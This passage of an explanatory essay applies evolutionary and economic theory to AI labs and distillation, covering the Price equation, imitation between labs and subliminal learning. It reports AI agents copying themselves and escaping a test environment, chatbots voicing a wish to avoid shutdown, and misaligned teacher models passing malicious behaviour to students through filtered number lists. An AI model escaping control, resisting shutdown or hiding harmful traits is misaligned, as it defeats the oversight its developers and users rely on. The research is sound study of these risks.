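Boudry and Friederich give a similar answer to the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Such an AI would already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to produce it, selfishness and deception would have to build up over many generations without prompting developers to select against them. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

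### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues objected in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this reasoning assumes central control. The many users, hobbyists and competitors who modify open-weight models look to them "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through countless separate decisions, often without a plan. He adds that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type, such as a selfish one. This is also an argument that variation will persist, but it assumes that the breeders want different things. If most of them try to raise the same few test scores, they may produce very similar models.

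Müller and colleagues also pointed out that a company may select for docility while others later select for something else, such as holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He blames the people who select for these traits, since they want the profits the traits bring.

He condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). Müller and colleagues replied that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotypic" traits. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Testers see only what a model does in the situations they try, so they may miss a very rare catastrophic failure.

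In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers probably select AI models by their behaviour without understanding their inner workings, and that this carries some risk. But he says breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing the underlying genetics. He is right that judging by outward traits does not turn breeding into blind selection. But an example in his paper with Friederich supports the other side. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes because a dormant gene became active again in the new variety.

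Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 conversations. If its developer tests it on 1,000 conversations, it has about a 90% chance of passing without a single failure. If people then have 10 million conversations with it every day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. In this example, the flaw that the tests missed spreads because the developer copies the whole model, not because anything has selected for the flaw. Müller and colleagues' reply therefore shows that breeding is risky, but it does not show that blind evolution has begun.

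Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is close, citing studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* makes a similar point about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Such escapes are serious failures of control, but they would start blind evolution only if the escaped agents also left successors that differed from one another and inherited their differences.

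Regulators would be helped to notice such a change by Rana and Singh's proposed "evolvability risk assessment", which examines the system around a model as well as the model's own abilities. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents are dangerous. He endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of such agents, but thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race between these agents and well-behaved AIs to follow, as with computer viruses and antivirus software, and doubts that either side would win permanently.

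### What Drexler thinks selection acts on

Boudry also argues that today's language models do not deceive people in the biological sense, because deceiving someone does not help a released model spread. He supports this by citing the engineer Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which Drexler revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive.

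An organism that dies before reproducing passes on no genes, so almost everything about organisms has to serve survival or reproduction. Developers of AI models select by other criteria. They keep the weights that make the fewest errors on training tasks, the architectures that learn most efficiently, the procedures that reliably produce useful models and the data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of these choices is aimed at the model's own survival.

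Training also differs from the death of unfit organisms because each adjustment to the weights starts from the network's previous state. Even a useless intermediate state therefore contributes to the finished model, whereas Drexler points out that a failed organism contributes nothing except its absence. This kind of training does not need a population, so much of what shapes a model is not selection among competing individuals.

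This is a strong reason to doubt that models acquire a drive to survive simply through training. But selection can favour traits that help a thing spread even if the thing has no drives, as it does in plants. This makes Boudry's claim about deception doubtful. If a company trains its next model on users' ratings, a wrong answer that convinces people can influence the successor, even though the model that gave it has nothing to gain. Drexler himself has a similar worry. He expects selection to favour AIs that please people, and thinks this could damage human judgment and values, much as social media algorithms have caused addiction by maximising engagement.

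Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares AI development to animal breeding, but he emphasises that AI teams can immediately adopt a useful architecture from another team and combine it with their own, whereas bats will never share the wings that birds evolved. If Drexler is right about what developers select, researchers could track a training procedure from lab to lab, as biologists track a resistance gene among bacteria, and count how many labs use it.

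## The view that selection acts on copied methods, with a model of imitation

A third view of the AI market starts from the training procedures that spread between labs. On this view, a lab that falls behind usually copies its most successful rival instead of going out of business. Economists and anthropologists developed the idea to explain how business practices and customs spread.

### Firms that copy success

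In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian asked how to explain the behaviour of firms that cannot know which decision will be most profitable. He began by supposing that they act at random. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be. Similarly, the firms that make a profit stay in the market, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

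Alchian then added foresight and copying. Firms copy whatever the successful firms they observe have in common. They do so because they cannot identify the best decision themselves, conditions keep changing, and they need to outdo their competitors. Copying also protects managers, because failure is easier to excuse when they followed convention than when they experimented. Alchian thought that many business habits, such as a standard markup on costs, were imitations of past success that had become rules.

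Copying can also produce new practices, because a firm that copies a rival imperfectly may acquire an unplanned feature that works, which other firms then copy. Alchian concluded that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

Firms that copy a successful rival may be copying one that was only lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run of success may be weak evidence of skill, especially when many people started. Rivals might also copy the training recipe of an AI lab that leads the rankings because it has more chips.

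According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists admire the article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists read it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The second reading suggests that surviving practices are close to the best possible, but Alchian claimed only that a firm has to be better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing.

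In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that routines play the role of genes in firms. Routines are a firm's established ways of doing things, and they persist as employees come and go. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, firms look for better techniques by doing research or by copying the best practice in the industry, and profitable firms expand. A good technique can therefore spread both because the firms that use it grow and because other firms adopt it.

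Nelson and Winter also stressed that routines are hard to copy from outside. A company that opens a second factory can keep checking it against the first, but a rival sees mainly the product and has to guess the rest. An AI lab's closest equivalent to a routine is its training recipe. The lab can run its own recipe again, while rivals must work it out from papers, former employees and the model's behaviour.

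### Copying in human culture and in AI

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson studied whom people copy in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Copying at random does not tend to make any custom more common, but biased copying can. People may prefer a custom because they judge it better or because most others follow it. They may also copy successful or prestigious people, and often take on those people's other habits too. Someone who wants to fish as well as the best fisherman in the village might copy his nets, his fishing spots and his lucky hat.

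Success-biased copying, meaning copying whoever is doing best, seems to fit AI labs well. Public leaderboards show which model is ahead, and every lab has a commercial reason to find out why.

None of these five writers was writing about AI. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply the theory of cultural evolution to it. They argue that people select AI models in several ways. Human raters choose between a model's answers during training, other people decide what goes into the training data, and customers choose between finished products by cost, usefulness and harmfulness. For example, Meta's LLaMA attracted attention because it was fairly small and therefore cheaper to use, and ChatGPT did better than many comparable models because it was more accessible and helpful. They also mention that selection can have unintended effects, such as chatbots expressing a stronger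 desire to avoid being shut down after training on human ratings.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people's preferences shape the models and the models then influence people. The people whose preferences guide the next generation of models will have spent years talking to the current one.

In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues observed that AI models were rapidly becoming more diverse, partly thanks to open-source software. They warned that regulation and market power might still leave only a few monolithic models, and called for research to measure how uniform a set of models is. Their paper is mainly about people and machines influencing one another. To get a theory of rival labs, one has to combine it with Alchian, Nelson and Winter's work on firms copying one another.

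### Jenkin's objection to blending

In the 1860s, most people thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. In *The Origin of Species* (1867), a review of Darwin's book, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that this blending would make a rare improvement fade away. The same problem affects populations whose members copy one another.

Jenkin imagined a species in which a million animals are born and 10,000 of them survive to breed. One animal has twice the usual chance of surviving, or 2 in 100, so it will probably die young. If it does survive, it will mate with an ordinary animal, and their young will have about one and a half times the usual chance. The advantage halves again in each later generation, so within a few generations it is too small to notice.

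Jenkin was concerned with a single unusual individual, but in *A century of variance*, Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) also credit him with a more general point about blending. If animals mate at random, blending halves the inherited part of a trait's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in every generation, because averages vary less than the things they average. The average of two dice, for example, is less often extreme than a single die. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance would be left. Selection would soon have almost no inherited variation to act on unless new variation kept arriving.

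Organisms avoid the problem because they pass on genes whole. A tall parent and a short one may have children of medium height, but the children still carry the genes for both, so some grandchildren can be tall or short again. Jenkin himself accepted that if descendants kept the advantage undiluted, they would soon replace everyone else.

AI labs probably copy in two ways. A lab can adopt a rival's published technique whole, as an animal inherits a gene. It can also learn part of a rival's recipe and combine it with its own habits, which is likely to produce a method somewhere between the two. Only the second kind dilutes a good method, but both make labs more alike, because even an undiluted technique no longer distinguishes labs once they all use it.

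### The Price equation

Verbal arguments about copying and selection can support almost any conclusion, because the outcome depends on how fast each works. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint about Hendrycks's paper. He pointed out that economics and evolutionary biology are full of mathematical models, and asked why not build one for AI.

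Cowen wanted the model to assume that, at least at first, people will spread the AIs that please them, as they had already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to assume that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward someone for results when the employer cannot watch everything they do. He accepted that AIs might still shirk under such contracts, but thought people would stop investing in AIs that shirked altogether.

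The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues answers part of this request, though its agents could not copy one another. A simpler tool, which can handle copying, is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in mean = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait value of each member of the population, such as a lab's score on a coding test. The member's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves or, for a lab, the factor by which its number of users grows. A lab whose users grow by 20% has w = 1.2. The symbol w̄ is the average of w, Δz is the difference between a member's trait and that of its successors, and E means the average over all members.

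Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. To calculate it, we multiply each lab's difference from the average growth by its difference from the average score, then average the results across labs. It is positive if labs with higher scores tend to grow faster, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures change within labs, as when a lab improves its own model or copies someone else's. It gives more weight to labs that grow more, because more people use their models. Dividing by w̄ means that only relative growth matters, so the mean score would not change merely because every lab's users doubled.

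The equation follows from the definition of an average. The new mean is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, because each lab's new trait is weighted by its growth. This is the sum of E(wz)/w̄ and E(wΔz)/w̄. Since Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄, where z̄ is the old mean, subtracting z̄ from the first term leaves Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Because the Price equation is true by definition, it cannot predict anything without assumptions about how labs grow and change. But it helps answer an objection to evolutionary theories of culture in *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012). The objection is that people improve ideas before passing them on, so deliberate changes outweigh random ones, and that a Darwinian theory of culture has to treat people as passive copyists. The equation does not require this, because deliberate improvements go into its second term. The objection still applies to anyone who explains AI progress by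 selection alone when the second term is much larger than the first.

### An illustration with four labs

Suppose four labs each have a quarter of the market, and their models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on some test, for a mean of 50. Each lab's number of users changes by a factor of 1 + 0.01(z − mean), where z is its model's score, so a lab 10 points above the mean grows by 10%. These numbers are invented to show how copying works.

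Without copying, the labs grow by factors of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The weakest lab's share falls from 25% to 17.5%, the strongest lab's rises to 32.5%, and the average score, weighted by share, rises 5 points to 55. The first term of the Price equation accounts for the whole increase, because no lab changed its model.

Now suppose that, before customers choose, each lab closes half the gap between its score and the average. The scores become 35, 45, 55 and 65. Their average is still 50, but halving the gaps cuts the variance to a quarter, from 500 to 125, as in the earlier example of three AI assistants with different growth rates. Because the scores differ less, customers' choices raise the average by only 1.25 points.

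If each lab instead closes half its gap to the leader, the scores become 50, 60, 70 and 80. The variance is again 125, but copying has raised the average to 65 before any customer makes a choice.

| | No copying | Half the gap to the average | Half the gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after copying | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Variance | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| Average after copying | 50 | 50 | 65 |
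| Points added by the market | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Final average | 55 | 51.25 | 66.25 |
| Leader's final share | 32.5% | 28.75% | 28.75% |

Copying the leader thus weakens competition between labs, and market shares change little, but the population changes more than three times as much as it would without copying.

Growth in this example rises in proportion to the score, so the market's contribution depends on the variance, much as in Fisher's theorem. Price (1972) wrote in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived the theorem and exactly what he meant by it.

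The order of events also matters when we apply the equation to real data. The table treats copying and customers' choices as separate steps, so the two contributions in the last column are 15 and 1.25. If we had measured the labs only at the beginning and the end, the total would still be 16.25, but the equation would split it into 2.5 for selection and 13.75 for change along the way. The split would differ because the equation would compare each lab's growth with its score before copying.

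### Whether copying is itself selection

The Price equation can also give different answers depending on what we count. Suppose the two weakest labs replace their methods with the leader's, while no lab gains or loses users. The scores go from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 80, 80, 60 and 80, and the average rises from 50 to 75.

If we count labs, there has been no selection. Every lab kept all its users, so the first term is zero, and all 25 points come from labs changing what they do. If we count methods, there has been a lot of selection. The leader's method went from one lab to three, the second-best method kept its one lab, and the other two died out. No method changed, so the second term is zero, and all 25 points come from some methods leaving more copies than others.

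Both calculations are correct. Boudry and Friederich claim that selection weakens when companies borrow from one another, which is true of selection among companies, but borrowing is how selection acts on methods. Hendrycks's worry about undesirable traits therefore still applies to labs that copy one another quickly. If a training method made models more profitable and less honest, it could reach every lab within a few rounds of copying, probably sooner than if it spread only as the lab that invented it won customers from its rivals.

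Counting methods works best when labs copy them whole. A lab that closes half its gap to the leader has not copied the leader's whole method. It may have adopted only some of the leader's techniques, and then we could count each technique separately. Or it may have blended the leader's practices with its own, which leaves no single thing to count.

### Innovation and the variation that remains

If the labs only copy, closing half the gap in every round, the variance falls from 500 to 125, then to about 31 and then to about 8. But real labs also invent methods.

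Suppose that in each round every lab closes a fraction m of its gap to the average, and innovation then adds new differences with variance U. Copying multiplies each gap by 1 − m, so it multiplies the variance by (1 − m)². If the variance is V in one round, it will be (1 − m)²V + U in the next. It stops changing when innovation adds exactly as much as copying removes, which happens when

V = U/(1 − (1 − m)²)

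With U = 100, the variance settles at about 526 if labs close 10% of the gap in each round, 133 if they close 50% and 101 if they close 90%. These variances would be the same if the labs copied the leader at these rates, because that also multiplies the gaps between them by 1 − m. Blending between two parents, which halves the variance, has the same effect as closing about 29% of the gap.

| Share of the gap closed each round | 10% | 50% | 90% |
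|---|---|---|---|
| Variance just after innovation | 526 | 133 | 101 |
| Variance after the next round of copying | 426 | 33 | 1 |
| Points the market would add just after innovation | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Points that copying the leader would add | 2.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

The third row assumes that the labs have equal shares and grow by the same rule as before. The last row also assumes that the leader is one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) above the average.

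The variance just after innovation never falls below 100, however fast labs copy, because copying cannot remove differences that have only just appeared. So copying alone does not use up variation as long as labs keep inventing things, but faster copying makes more of the variance new. The share that is new in each round rises from about a fifth when labs close 10% of the gap to 99% when they close 90%. At that rate, a lab would have an advantage only until its rivals next copied it, and the timing of releases would matter a great deal. If customers chose just after copying instead of just after innovation, the market would add about a hundredth of a point.

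How much variation remains depends on who copies whom as well as on how fast they copy. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that human cultures may preserve diversity through local conformity, in which people copy those around them. If the labs that score 20 and 40 copy only each other until they are identical, and the labs that score 60 and 80 do the same, the scores become 30, 30, 70 and 70, and the variance falls only from 500 to 400. If all four labs copied the overall average until they matched it, the variance would fall to zero. Labs that share a language, a country or a software community might form such local groups.

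### March on learning too fast

The model assumes that how much labs copy does not affect how much they innovate. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) gives reasons to doubt this, stating that "learning and imitation inhibit experimentation". It distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the improvement of what already works. Exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because its rewards are quicker and more certain.

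March simulated an organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 questions, each with one correct answer. The organisation also had an official view, which began blank. In each period, people changed their beliefs to match the official view with a fixed probability, and the official view shifted towards the majority opinion of members who were right more often than it was. Nobody could check the answers directly. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings.

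The members eventually all agreed, though not always on the right answers. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned slowly, because it could improve its official view only by learning from people who disagreed with it, and fast learners stopped disagreeing too soon. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed.

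Until everyone agreed, most of the benefits of diversity came from the slow learners, but the fast learners knew more. March therefore saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly when others were learning fast. An AI lab that spent money on an unusual approach might be in the same position if its rivals could copy what worked and ignore what failed.

March also replaced some members with newcomers whose beliefs were random. When people learned fast, moderate turnover improved the official view, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. When each correct answer had a 2% chance of changing in each period and no members were replaced, knowledge rose at first and then declined until the official view was no better than guessing. Replacing 10% of the members in each period prevented this. March added that newcomers would help much less if they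 already shared the organisation's views. AI labs that recruit mainly from one another may therefore gain less diversity from staff turnover.

March's simulation describes people in one organisation, so it is only indirect evidence about rival firms. AI labs can run experiments to find out whether a method works, which the people in his simulation could not do. That should make premature agreement less dangerous for labs, at least on questions they can test cheaply.

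March's point about crowding out can be added to the model of imitation by supposing that innovation declines in proportion to copying, so that U is 90 when labs close 10% of the gap, 50 when they close 50% and 10 when they close 90%. The variance then settles at about 474, 67 and 10, and copying the leader would add about 2.2, 4.1 and 2.9 points in a round. Very fast copying no longer gives the fastest progress, because there is less worth copying. How much variation remains therefore depends on whether copying replaces labs' own research or adds to it.

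March's second model gives labs a reason to keep exploring if most of the profit goes to the best model. He considered organisations whose results vary by chance and asked which is likely to finish first. Against a single competitor, a higher average helps and variability makes no difference. Variability matters more as the number of competitors grows, because the winner will usually be an organisation with an exceptional result. A lab that follows common practice is unlikely to come last, but it may have little chance of winning.

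### What the model leaves out

The model of imitation takes the strength of customers' preferences as given. If growth depended on the score five times as strongly, the market would add five times as many points, and copying would look less important by comparison. The model also assumes that copying is free, immediate and equally fast for every lab. Real labs need time and chips to copy a method, so the leader can stay ahead even if every other lab eventually reaches its earlier position. How fast labs copy in practice has to be measured.

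The labs in the model also cannot pass the leader by copying, because each closes only a fraction of the gap. Alchian, by contrast, expected some imperfect imitators to do better than the original by accident. An imitator could also combine the best techniques of two rivals and outdo both. The model includes all such effects in U, along with deliberate research. It treats everything in U as equally likely to help or harm, although researchers presumably choose projects that they expect to succeed.

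The model of imitation leaves out Cowen's principal-agent contracts, since the labs' customers choose whichever AI models score higher. It also leaves out new firms and bankruptcies, and it describes each lab by a single number that everyone can see.

### Visible traits and hidden ones

That last simplification may be the most important, because labs do not copy all of a model's traits in the same way. A lab can see that a rival's model is cheaper, faster or better at coding, and it copies these traits on purpose. Traits such as a tendency to flatter users or to fail in rare situations are harder to observe. Labs do not set out to copy them, but may pick them up along with the traits they want.

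Even a good trait may fail to spread if others cannot recognise it or learn it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people pass on strategies that machines have found. There were 30 populations, each made up of five generations of eight players. Half began with three machine players and five people, and the other half with eight people. Participants did not know whether the players they learned from were machines. According to the researchers, how difficult a strategy is to pass on and whether people can recognise that it works both affect whether it outlasts the machines. AI labs can easily recognise and copy a rival's price cut. A better way of cleaning data may have obvious effects, but a lab can easily keep the procedure secret.

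Whether a hidden trait spreads depends on how much labs copy at once. Suppose the leading lab's model flatters users in 30% of conversations and its three rivals' models do so in 10%, so the average is 15%. If the rivals copy only a technique that improves coding and has no effect on flattery, the average stays at 15%. If they copy the leader's data and training methods wholesale and close half the gap in every trait, their models will flatter users in 20% of conversations, and the average will rise to 22.5%. The flattery spreads because the rivals copy it along with the coding ability, even though no customer asked for it and no lab intended it.

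Wholesale copying can also spread good traits that nobody has noticed, such as an unusual reluctance to invent facts. But it makes hidden traits more alike across the market, so a flaw in one model is more likely to be a flaw in all of them. Copying only visible traits could instead produce models that get nearly identical test scores but behave differently in situations the tests do not cover. The scores would then be a poor measure of how much variation is left.

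## What a model inherits when trained on another model's outputs

Distillation can pass on traits that a lab never meant to copy. How closely the student resembles its teacher depends heavily on the trait, and often on whether the two models started from the same base model.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

In distillation, a teacher model answers a set of questions, and the developer throws out answers that are wrong or badly formatted. A training algorithm then adjusts the student model's weights so that the student is more likely to write the remaining answers.

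A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The finished text contains only the tokens it picked. Suppose a teacher model, asked for its favourite animal, answers "cat" with probability 40%, "dog" with 35% and "owl" with 25%. A student model trained on 100 of its answers will see "owl" about 25 times, give or take four. If the student trains on the probabilities instead, one question gives it the exact figure for "owl" and for every other word the teacher might have used.

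Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students both ways in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly using Pythia, a family of small open models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. To train on probabilities, they had the student write continuations of ordinary documents while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. This needed less training than learning from text. A few hundred passages, reused many times, passed on a preference about 90% as well as 20,000 different passages did.

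A company can use the probabilities when it distils its own model or an open-weight model that it runs itself. Companies that sell access to a closed model mostly return only text, so a lab that distils a rival's model without permission, as some labs allege others do, usually has only text to train on. Probabilities are also hard to use if the two models split text into tokens differently. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they could use only the tokens that matched in both vocabularies.

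### Style before skill

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested the idea that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated their imitation models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, which impressed the raters, but not its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers needed better base models.

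By early 2025, open base models were much stronger, and reasoning models had become available as teachers. These models wrote out long chains of working before they answered, so their text showed how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta had pretrained, on about 800,000 samples from its own reasoning model. One Qwen student solved 72.6% of the 2024 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with no teacher.

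Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues needed far less data in *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model, and its score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the Qwen model probably knew most of what it needed from pretraining, and the examples got it to work through problems at length. If so, Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model limits what imitation can achieve, though that limit had risen by 2025.

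### Owls in lists of numbers

A teacher model's style and skill are visible in its answers. In a 2025 preprint, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also inherit a trait that readers cannot find in those answers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

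Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt that made it love owls, then asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from its replies and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on what was left. They then asked the student about its favourite animal without mentioning owls. Training on numbers might by itself change which animals a model names, so they trained a control student the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student.

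The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was "misaligned", meaning it gave malicious answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still became more likely to give harmful answers.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American, in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that she suspects the filtering let some meaningful references through. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the ones associated with a trait better than chance. A later test supports him. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving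 teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. It covers a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *d* to its weights. On some unrelated set of questions, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student starts with the old weights, so *Jd* is exactly the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One small step of training to close the gap changes the student's weights by

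*s* = *α* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *α* is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher did, we multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up:

*s* · *d* = *α* |*Jd*|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student against the teacher's own change, whatever the questions are about, and usually moves it partly in the same direction. If the teacher got its trait from training on some goal, a small enough imitation step also brings the student closer to that goal.

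Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a toy model with two weights, both equal to 1. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to 1.2 and 1.1. Each model answers a number question with the sum of its weights, so the teacher gives 2.3 and the student 2.0. Training the student to match the teacher's answer raises each of its weights by 0.15. If a model's liking for owls is twice its first weight plus its second, the student's liking rises from 3 to 3.45, nearly the teacher's 3.5, even though none of its training questions were about owls.

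The theorem applies to a single very small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, and it gives no guarantee if the student starts from a different base model. Let *a* be the change that loving owls makes to the teacher's outputs on the number questions, and *b* the change that it would make to the student's. To the same approximation, imitation pushes the student towards owls in proportion to *a* · *b*. When the models start out identical, *a* and *b* match, so the product is a square. If they start out different, it can be positive, zero or negative. For example, if loving owls makes one model write 87 more often and another write 412 more often, the second can't learn to love owls from the first model's numbers.

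In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without using a teacher model. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers and left selected numbers out of the training signal. They found preliminary evidence that the numbers that work best vary from model to model, even between models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data.

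### Inheritance is uneven even within a family

OpenAI no longer lets outsiders fine-tune GPT-4.1, so van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 on three open models. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma3-4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Teacher and student always came from the same model. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, of which the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering, and they trained on each set with five random seeds. Every student had a control trained the same way on numbers that the same model wrote without the special prompt.

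Qwen students inherited some preferences strongly. Those whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the controls. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Sometimes it reversed, and Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the controls to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. In the animal experiments, training also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that properly answered the question from about 99% to about 50%.

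The failure in Ministral might mean that its numbers contain no trace of the trait, or that the student does not pick up the trace. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) separated these possibilities in other models by searching for the system prompt that would make a teacher's numbers most probable. On data from Qwen teachers, the search found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also recovered the animal from the numbers of two Llama models whose students had barely changed.

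Hu and colleagues then changed how the Llama students trained. In one version, they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt. In another, they adjusted only the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers. With either change, the students acquired the preference. A student can therefore fail to acquire a trait in an ordinary training run but acquire it from the same data when trained differently.

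### How a faint signal adds up

A single list of numbers has almost no effect on which animals a student model prefers, but thousands of lists can have a large effect. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens. They scored each list by how much more probable it was under the prompt that made the teacher love owls than under neutral prompts. The teacher's lists score above zero on average, because a model's replies fit the prompt that produced them better, on average, than they fit any other prompt.

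Liu and colleagues also measured how far the student moved along a "trait direction", roughly the difference between the model's behaviour with the owl prompt and without it. After one training step, the correlation between a list's score and the student's movement was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27 across four tests. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement ranged from 0.77 to 0.85.

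A student model drifts towards its teacher's trait when many small pushes during training add up faster than the noise. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time behaves similarly. Ten tosses are too few to reveal the bias, but after 10,000 we should expect 200 more heads than tails, which is twice the typical random variation.

To test whether the drift causes the change in behaviour, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the student from moving far along the trait direction. Qwen students then named owls in 1.7% of replies instead of 30.7%, and gave malicious replies 6.4% of the time instead of 29.5%. Their accuracy on the number task hardly changed. A lab could use such a penalty against a trait it already suspects, but not against one that nobody has thought to measure.

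### When the base models differ

Liu and colleagues also paired teachers and students from three families. Each teacher produced 40,000 lists of numbers. The researchers used the untrained student to pick the 10,000 lists that pointed most strongly towards owls, then trained the student on only those, which should have given the trait the best chance of being passed on. The table shows how often the students named owls.

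| | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama teacher | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma teacher | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Untrained Qwen and Llama models name owls about 1% of the time, so the preference hardly passed between families. Malicious behaviour did not pass between families either. Qwen students of a malicious Qwen teacher gave malicious replies 45% of the time, but every student whose teacher came from another family did so less than 1% of the time. These students had still learned to predict the next token of the selected lists with at least 96% accuracy.

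Blank, Bhatia and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Qwen students trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher named the teacher's favourite animal no more often than Qwen did without that training, whether the favourite was cats, dogs or tigers.

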